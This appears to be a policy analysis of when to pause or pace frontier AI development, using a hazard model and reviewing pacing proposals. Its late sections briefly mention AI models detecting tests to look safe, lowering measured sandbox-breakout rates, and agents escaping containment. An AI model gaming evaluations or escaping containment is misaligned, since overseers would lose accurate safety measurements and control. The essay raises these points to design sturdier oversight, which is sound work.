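| 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 9.7 | 0.2 | 1.291 | 0.010 | 0.101 |
| 15.1 | 0.5 | 1.040 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| 17.3 | 0.8 | 0.555 | 0.233 | −0.185 |

A month's pause cuts the most risk when it comes early, even though most of the danger comes much later. Knowledge gained at the start protects against all of that danger, and the first model is fairly safe to run while researchers work. By month 15.1, three quarters of the hazard is still ahead, but pausing is more than 20 times as dangerous as it was at the start.

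After month 15.9, pausing adds more danger than it removes. That date moves to month 16.7 if the computing power freed by the pause goes to safety research. It moves to month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers, because research then continues at only half its usual speed.

### A pause of twelve months

Multiplying 0.117 by 12 gives 1.40, which is more than the total hazard. Each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to reduce, so the benefit of a pause grows more slowly than its length. With research at its usual level, a 12-month pause reduces the hazard by as much as (1 − e^(−12m))/m = 7.48 months at the initial value would. This lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.875, to 0.511, which leaves a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

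If the freed computing power goes to safety research, m rises to 0.186. A twelve-month pause then raises S by 2.23, which removes 89 percent of the later hazard and leaves 0.149. Running the first model during the pause adds 0.011, for a total hazard of 0.160. This gives a 15 percent probability of catastrophe, 60 percentage points lower than without the pause.

The same pause at month 15.1 would cut the risk by only about 24 points. The laboratory would already have incurred a quarter of the full-speed hazard, and running the more dangerous model during the pause would add another 0.256. In these comparisons the laboratory resumes at its old pace, so none of the benefit comes from a fast restart, which can make a pause useful even if the laboratory learns nothing during it.

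### When does a later pause do better?

Two changes could make waiting worthwhile. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, so the same pause would produce more knowledge. Transfer might also be imperfect, so knowledge gained early loses some of its value by the time the most dangerous models arrive. Gan assumes that a fraction e^(−dΔF) of knowledge survives an advance of ΔF in capability. If d is 0.69, half survives as capability rises from 0 to 1.

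Compare a pause that starts at t₁ with an equally long one that starts later, at t₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the knowledge from each pause that still protects at a later moment u, and let E₁ and E₂ be the hazard incurred during each pause. The later pause is better if

∫ λ(u)[e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂)] du > ∫ λ(u)[1 − e^(−z₁)] du + (E₂ − E₁).

The first integral, from t₂ to the end of development, measures the extra protection the later pause gives. The second, from t₁ to t₂, measures the protection the laboratory gives up by waiting. The last term is the extra danger of pausing with a stronger model.

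Gan calculates the best date for a 12-month pause in four cases, with the freed computing power going to safety research. He scales the hazards so that the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent in each case.

| Safety productivity by the end | Knowledge retained | Best start | Cut if the pause starts at once | Cut from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
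| Tripled | 100% | Month 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | 50% | Month 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | 50% | Month 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Tripling productivity does not change the best date if all knowledge carries over. Losing half the knowledge, on its own, moves the best date by two months, but moving it gains only 0.03 points. Waiting helps noticeably only when productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, and even then it lowers the final probability of catastrophe just from 30 to 27 percent.

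Research productivity triples over the whole capability range, but it rises slowly at first. By month 9.2, capability has covered 18 percent of the range, and research is only 22 percent more productive than at the start. Whether that gain justifies waiting depends on how much good an immediate pause would already have done. The next table applies the condition to the two cases with tripled productivity, comparing a pause at month 9.2 with one at month 0, with amounts in cumulative hazard.

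| Effect of waiting until month 9.2 | All knowledge retained | Half retained |
|---|---|---|
| Extra protection afterwards | 0.053 | 0.137 |
| Protection given up beforehand | 0.109 | 0.069 |
| Extra hazard during the pause | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Net saving | −0.090 | 0.044 |

Delaying the pause helps much more when some knowledge fades. If all knowledge carries over, an immediate pause removes 89 percent of later hazard and a later pause removes 93 percent. If half of the knowledge fades, an immediate pause removes 67 percent of the final model's hazard and a later pause removes 79 percent.

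Building for nine months before pausing is a form of front-loading, because the laboratory accepts the hazard of the early steps to study better models. Amodei may be right that stronger models teach researchers more, but in this scenario that alone doesn't justify building first. Supporters must also show that lessons from weaker models fade. If they are wrong about both, so that productivity is constant and lessons transfer fully, a pause at month 9.2 cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 51 percentage points instead of 60. That loss is larger than the gain they hoped for.

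### Steeper rises and sudden jumps

Tripling may be too low. In the same scenario, capability research goes ten times as fast with a model from the end of development as with one from the start, given the same computing power. Gan doesn't test an equally steep rise for safety research, but one could do so with his formula.

If safety productivity rises tenfold and all knowledge carries over, pausing at once is still best and cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 59 percentage points. If half the knowledge fades, it is best to start the pause around month 8, which cuts the probability by about 49.8 points, compared with 45.8 for pausing at once. A much steeper rise in productivity therefore increases the gain from waiting only from 3 points to 4.

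The best date is slightly earlier than with tripled productivity because some safety research happens during development, and it becomes more productive too. That research protects the later models better, so a larger share of the remaining danger comes early.

The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reaches a related result for a laboratory that never pauses and instead diverts computing power from its customers to safety. In the paper's main scenario, the ratio of safety computing to customer computing should fall over time. It can rise only if safety productivity grows more than 3.16-fold during development.

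A sudden jump in the productivity of safety research is a better argument for waiting than a steady rise. Suppose that six months in, models first show some behaviour that researchers need to study, and safety research immediately becomes twice as productive. By Gan's formula, pausing just after the jump would cut the probability of catastrophe by about 62 percentage points, compared with 59 for an immediate pause, even if all knowledge carried over. Amodei's description of how today's models differ from those of 2023 sounds more like a jump than a steady rise. But to justify waiting on these grounds, developers would need a reason to expect the next jump soon, before models become much more dangerous.

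The best time to start a pause also depends on its length. If the laboratory can stop for only one month, and productivity triples with full transfer, the best start is near month 11 instead of month 0. One month of research at the start removes only 17 percent of later hazard, which leaves most of it for more productive research to reduce. The gain from waiting is again small, since a pause near month 11 cuts the probability by about 7.0 points, compared with 6.5 for a pause at month 0.

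Waiting to pause is more valuable when development is slower. When Gan extends the full-speed period to 36 months, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1, assuming tripled productivity and half transfer. Starting then cuts the probability by 50.0 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for pausing immediately. In both cases with full transfer, pausing immediately is still best.

### Where the 75 and 40 percent come from

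All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments that the risk is 75 percent at full speed and that good regulation could reduce it to about 40 percent. The project offered both numbers "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty.

Multiplying every hazard by the same factor changes the gain from waiting but not the best time to start the pause. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the best start in the fourth case would still be month 9.2, but the gain from waiting would shrink from 3.1 percentage points to about 0.8.

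The 40 percent is more of a problem, because the AI Futures Project did not have a 12-month pause in mind. It was describing a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. A company could meet the cap by withdrawing a misaligned model, choosing a safer but more expensive design, or restricting what its agents can do, as well as by doing more research. Gan instead attributes the whole reduction to 12 months of research at the usual level, and solves for the m that would produce it:

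0.0024 × (1 − e^(−12m))/m + 1.386 × e^(−12m) = 0.511.

The first term is the hazard during the pause, and the second is the hazard that remains afterwards. The result is 0.0861, the figure used throughout. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calls this use of the 40 percent a modeling choice and acknowledges that it makes safety research productive.

If 12 months of ordinary research would reduce the probability only to 60 percent, m would be 0.037, and an immediate pause with the extra computing power would cut the probability by about 32 percentage points instead of 60. With tripled productivity, waiting about three months would now be better even with full transfer, because a weaker pause leaves more danger for better research to remove. But waiting would cut the probability by less than a fifth of a point more than pausing immediately.

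### Danger that continues after development

The scenario also assumes that danger ends when capability reaches 1, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. This assumption favors early pauses, because if the danger continued, a late pause would still protect against all the danger that came after it.

Suppose four fifths of the total hazard came after development ended. With tripled productivity and full transfer, Gan's formula would then put the best start between months 11 and 12, and waiting would gain nearly 3 points. The finding that more productive research isn't enough to justify waiting therefore depends on most of the danger coming before development ends.

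The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late. It argues that going too fast is most dangerous then, and that the time is more useful because smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. In Gan's terms, the group is claiming that safety productivity rises steeply. It also expects a company that catches its model misbehaving to withdraw it, whereas Gan's laboratory keeps running its newest model throughout the pause. Withdrawing the model would remove most of the danger of a late pause, although researchers might lose its help. But it wouldn't change the best date in either case with full transfer, because a later pause would give up more protection than it gained even if the pause itself were perfectly safe.

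### Learning from the steps themselves

Supporters of "build to learn" might object that the model leaves out most of what they mean by learning. In Gan's equations, taking a step adds nothing to safety knowledge and matters only because it may make later research more productive. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, by contrast, includes learning from scaling up.

If the laboratory also learned directly from each step, the total hazard would be lower, but that would not be a reason to take the steps before the pause. The laboratory takes the same steps whether it pauses early or late, so it would have learned the same direct lessons by the time it reached any given level of capability. An early pause would only delay those lessons along with the dangers they protect against. The lessons would favor building first only if they made research during the pause more productive, and the model already accounts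 for that effect.

### What does "at once" mean?

Month 0 in the scenario is when AI can fully automate coding, so Gan's results don't show whether to pause before then. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030. They agree on aggressive pacing once AI reaches roughly that level, but disagree about whether to start today.

One of their reasons for starting earlier is the common doubt that a late pause would ever happen, since models may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that the first one has arrived. Even a modest delay could cancel the benefit of waiting. In the fourth case, where month 9.2 is the best start, officials who planned to pause then but acted five months late would cut the probability of catastrophe by only about 40 percentage points, compared with 44.8 if they had paused at month 0.

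## How can rules allow for not knowing which kind of learning dominates?

Officials who write pacing rules must commit to them before they know how productive safety research is. Gan asks what they can safely promise. Pacing proposals usually promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay to keep a rival from taking the lead. In his scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, and each level of capability may arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

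### When nobody can keep both promises

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. At the fitted productivity, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17.2 months to do that. It has at most 30 months: the 18 that full-speed development takes plus the 12 of permitted delay. Less productive research takes proportionally longer, so the laboratory can't finish in time if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2/30). Below that, no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the delay limit, because changing the order or pace of the work doesn't produce the knowledge any faster.

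Even 0.57 is too optimistic, since a laboratory that spends everything on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore considers a plan in which the laboratory stops advancing for 12 months, puts all its computing power into safety research, and then resumes its original path a year late. By then it needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep to the old pace, so the rest can stay on safety. Under this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any plan would work.

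At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, their smallest possible loss under a plan of this type would be 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety productivity is therefore valuable even if it only confirms what Gan assumed.

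The limit on delay may also be longer than a year. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that a lead of a few months in research matters less. If the limit were 24 months, the minimum productivity in Gan's formula would fall from 0.57 to 0.41.

Gan's plan relies on learning by waiting, because the laboratory spends its first year studying a model it already has. If half of that knowledge fades as capability rises, the plan works only if research productivity is above the fitted value. If stronger models instead triple the productivity of research, the uncertain range widens, and the productivity known to be enough is then 2.9 times the known minimum, up from 1.2 times.

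A ceiling on the hazard in any one month can also leave more risk overall, because it can push a pause to a worse date. When productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best start for a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Under a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. Research done in an earlier pause would not protect the final models well enough, and a later pause would begin after the hazard had passed the ceiling. The best permitted date cuts the probability of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 at month 9.2.

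### Letting the date slip or letting the risk vary

A ceiling makes the laboratory slow down just enough to stay below it, so the delay depends on how fast research lowers the hazard. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

Fixed shares of computing power have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research depends on computing power and on the AI model doing the research, but not on safety knowledge. Each level of capability therefore arrives on the same date whether safety research succeeds or fails, and all the uncertainty is about how large the risk will be.

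If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down this way increases the danger, because the laboratory takes the same steps but spends longer with every model. That is why capping capability research at 7.7 percent of computing power raised the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the earlier comparison with an early pause. The increase is modest because, by Gan's formula, about 11 of the 12 months the cap adds come in the lower half of the capability range, where models are still fairly safe.

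A lag rule allows a laboratory to use only older models for AI research, and it adds more of its delay near the end. Gan tests a lag of 21 months, which adds the same year of delay. If safety research achieves nothing, this lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because the laboratory spends the added time with its most dangerous models.

Gan also adjusted each rule to ten different versions of how safety research might work. The table gives the range of changes in the probability of catastrophe.

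| Rule | Least favourable version | Most favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Pause with extra safety research | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Monthly ceiling | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |

The ceiling gives the best result in some cases and the worst in others. Delay late in development is useful if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if danger continues after development ends. Rules that move computing power into safety early are a better choice for a regulator who doesn't know whether either is true.

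### What the live proposals assume about learning

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort to create tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the Institute for Progress, the request rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to pace development is a good response. People could support that option whether they think we learn more by building or by waiting.

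The letter leaves open what governments would do with the tools. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets opponents attack policies that pacing's supporters don't want. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. The Institute for Progress's version would restrict only research that crosses a danger threshold, so capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

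The AI Futures Project made more specific suggestions in August. Its four options depend on different sources of learning, roughly as follows.

| Option | Example | Main source of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Time to prepare better rules |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Research on existing models |
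| Lag on models used for AI research | Nine months | Experience with each model before it helps build others |
| Cap on assessed risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Anything that assessors agree lowers the risk |

The project suggested beginning with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and then choosing either minimum shares or a lag. It considered the risk cap the best system if governments could run it well. A company with strong evidence of safety could advance, which would give everyone more time with capable AI to help with research. But assessors would need to estimate a danger that nobody has measured, while companies pressed them for low numbers. The example cap is also very loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

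By November the project was warning against relying on such assessments for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticizes rules that let a company deploy a model once it convinces outside auditors that the model is safe. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on their own judgement under heavy commercial pressure. Westover also compares waiting until a model fails its assessment with driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making it, before anyone deployed it.

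Westover would start with a six-month lag, a limit on computing power for AI research, or both, and develop better risk assessment in the meantime. This changes the project's immediate priorities more than its ideal, because the project had already said in August that the risk cap would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run well.

To enforce a limit on computing power, officials need to know how companies use it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish a breakdown that independent auditors check. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. In a shorter post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion",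 in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

The choice between a computing cap and a lag depends partly on what is making AI research faster. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 percent after allowing for the growth in computing power that would accompany better AI researchers. This lower figure favours limiting computing power. In one model Tadepalli uses, halving research computing slows progress by about 27 percent if labour stays the same. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally use both,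 because a cap slows research immediately and a lag helps more over the long term.

### How much time would Amodei's plan buy?

In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Embedded evaluators are independent people with roughly an employee's access who check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes. Anthropic has begun working with some.

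The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. The plan would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The wait gives researchers time to study a model that already exists, which is most useful if they can learn a lot from it within a few months.

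For the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimated how much a waiting period would delay AI progress if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about 2 months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about 3.5 to 5 months later. These figures are medians of wide ranges. In September, Amodei had written about gaining an extra year or two for safety work. By Lifland's estimates, the waiting period alone would add less than half a year.

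Lifland thinks that even two years would be far too short and that many years are needed. That is longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout this period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks. The company has also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pre-training would not start before January. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

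Amodei's plan is mild, so it suits only a world in which safety research is productive. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risk very small. Two other parts of the plan would give some protection if Amodei is wrong. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law.

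### Studying a model before using it

A developer could train a stronger model, keep it contained while researchers study it, and only then release it or let it work on AI research. This avoids most of the state hazard of ordinary use, but not the step hazard of training the model.

Suppose the step hazard is 0.03 and the contained model carries a state hazard of 0.0004 a month, so studying it for three months adds only 0.0012. If researchers could have spent those months on the previous model instead and learned enough to cut the step hazard by a fifth, then by training first the developer accepted 0.006 of avoidable hazard, five times what the study added. A designer who overestimates learning-by-doing will tend to miss this hazard because the study looks so safe.

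Containment also fails if the important lessons come from wide use. In Gans's model, adoption reveals the harm, so a small group of testers would probably miss it. The AI model might also behave well because it detects the test, or it might escape, as the agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. A designer who suspects that most of the learning comes from use can release the AI model to a few customers at a time, but each stage adds exposure.

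Strict rules about dangerous behaviour can make this problem worse. Westover warns that companies may avoid releasing models, or giving them tasks on which they might misbehave, if bad results would stop development. People would then know less about what the most capable models can do.

### Reserving computing power for safety

OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured on aligning superintelligence over four years. The AI Futures Project would turn such pledges into a legal minimum, starting at about 5 percent and rising to perhaps 25 percent. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the reserved computing power for capability research would then be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. However, companies may keep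 their best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking this computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. In its main case, taking it from customers, with the largest share taken early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose services worth about two months of the usual supply. The best rule tested that could also slow capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

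Taking computing power from customers is also a fairly safe choice for a regulator who may be wrong about research, because it doesn't change when capabilities arrive. If the research achieves nothing, customers lose some service but the hazard doesn't rise, whereas a cap on capability research would have raised it.

The reserve does little good if safety knowledge comes mainly with time or from watching models in use. In Gan's model, 20 times as much computing power makes safety research only 2.74 times as fast, partly because half of ordinary learning needs no computing power. The reserve can do harm if safety work also improves capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that committing to fixed shares in advance has little downside except in that case.

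### Letting outsiders in

Giving outside researchers access to existing models can increase learning without anyone taking another step. If the designer has overestimated how much there is still to learn from those models, little is lost. The loss is greater if access makes it easier to steal a model or its methods, because rivals would then catch up sooner. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do part of the auditing, since auditors can erase an AI's memory afterwards to protect company secrets.

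The kind of access evaluators have also matters, because a company can answer their questions accurately without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Embedded evaluators can look for themselves, but they usually check whether a company follows its own safety plan, and a company could pass that check with a plan built on wrong assumptions about learning. Regulators could also ask embedded evaluators to record which safety findings came from new models and which from old ones, to start collecting the evidence on productivity that Gan's regulator lacks.

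### Releasing the risk budget in parts

A regulator could also divide the risk budget and release each part only after measuring a fall in hazard. Suppose the budget is 0.10 and developers want to take four steps. Without learning, each step would carry a hazard of 0.04. Supporters of "build to learn" forecast that the lessons from each step will cut the hazard of the next by 40 percent, but the real figure is 10 percent.

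| Step | Forecast hazard | Actual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.0240 | 0.0360 |
| 3 | 0.0144 | 0.0324 |
| 4 | 0.0086 | 0.0292 |
| Total | 0.0870 | 0.1376 |

The regulator approves the first step and will allow the second only when its assessed hazard falls to 0.024. The assessors put it at 0.036, so she withholds permission, although 0.06 of the budget is unused. If she had approved all four steps based on the forecast, the total hazard would have exceeded the budget by more than a third.

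Researchers can then try learning by waiting. If work on the existing model removes 5 percent of the next step's hazard each month, the hazard will fall to 0.024 in about eight months. At a state hazard of 0.001 a month, the wait adds 0.008 of risk. Development would have continued without a pause if the original forecast had been right, so the regulator doesn't need to know beforehand which kind of learning will work.

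Theory gives this approach some support. *Robust Technology Regulation* proves that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by setting a quota on development and revising it as she learns. This quota is similar to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo later derived. But a budget released in parts can't guarantee a date, because slow research delays the next release.

Staged release fails if the first step teaches little but the second would have taught a lot. The regulator would stop just before the informative model, and researchers might learn almost nothing more from the old one. Waiting would also add risk, because state hazard of 0.001 a month would use up the remaining 0.06 in five years even if nobody took another step.

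An inaccurate measurement is more dangerous, because it leads the regulator to release the budget when she should withhold it. Suppose she relies on the rate at which agents break out of a sandbox. If that rate falls because models have learned to recognize the test, she could approve all four steps and reach the full 0.138. She could guard against this by requiring the fall to appear in several kinds of test, including some the developer has never seen, and by treating unclear results as no improvement.

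Rare failures also require a lot of testing. Assessors would need about 2,500 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 3 percent to 1.8 percent, and about 260,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 0.03 percent to 0.018 percent.

The size of the first part matters most if the designer is wrong about how dangerous the first step is, because a catastrophe may rule out a second decision. A small first part limits that danger, but only if developers can take a step that is just as small. The regulator also has to hold back enough of the budget to cover the state hazard of existing models while she waits for the next measurement.
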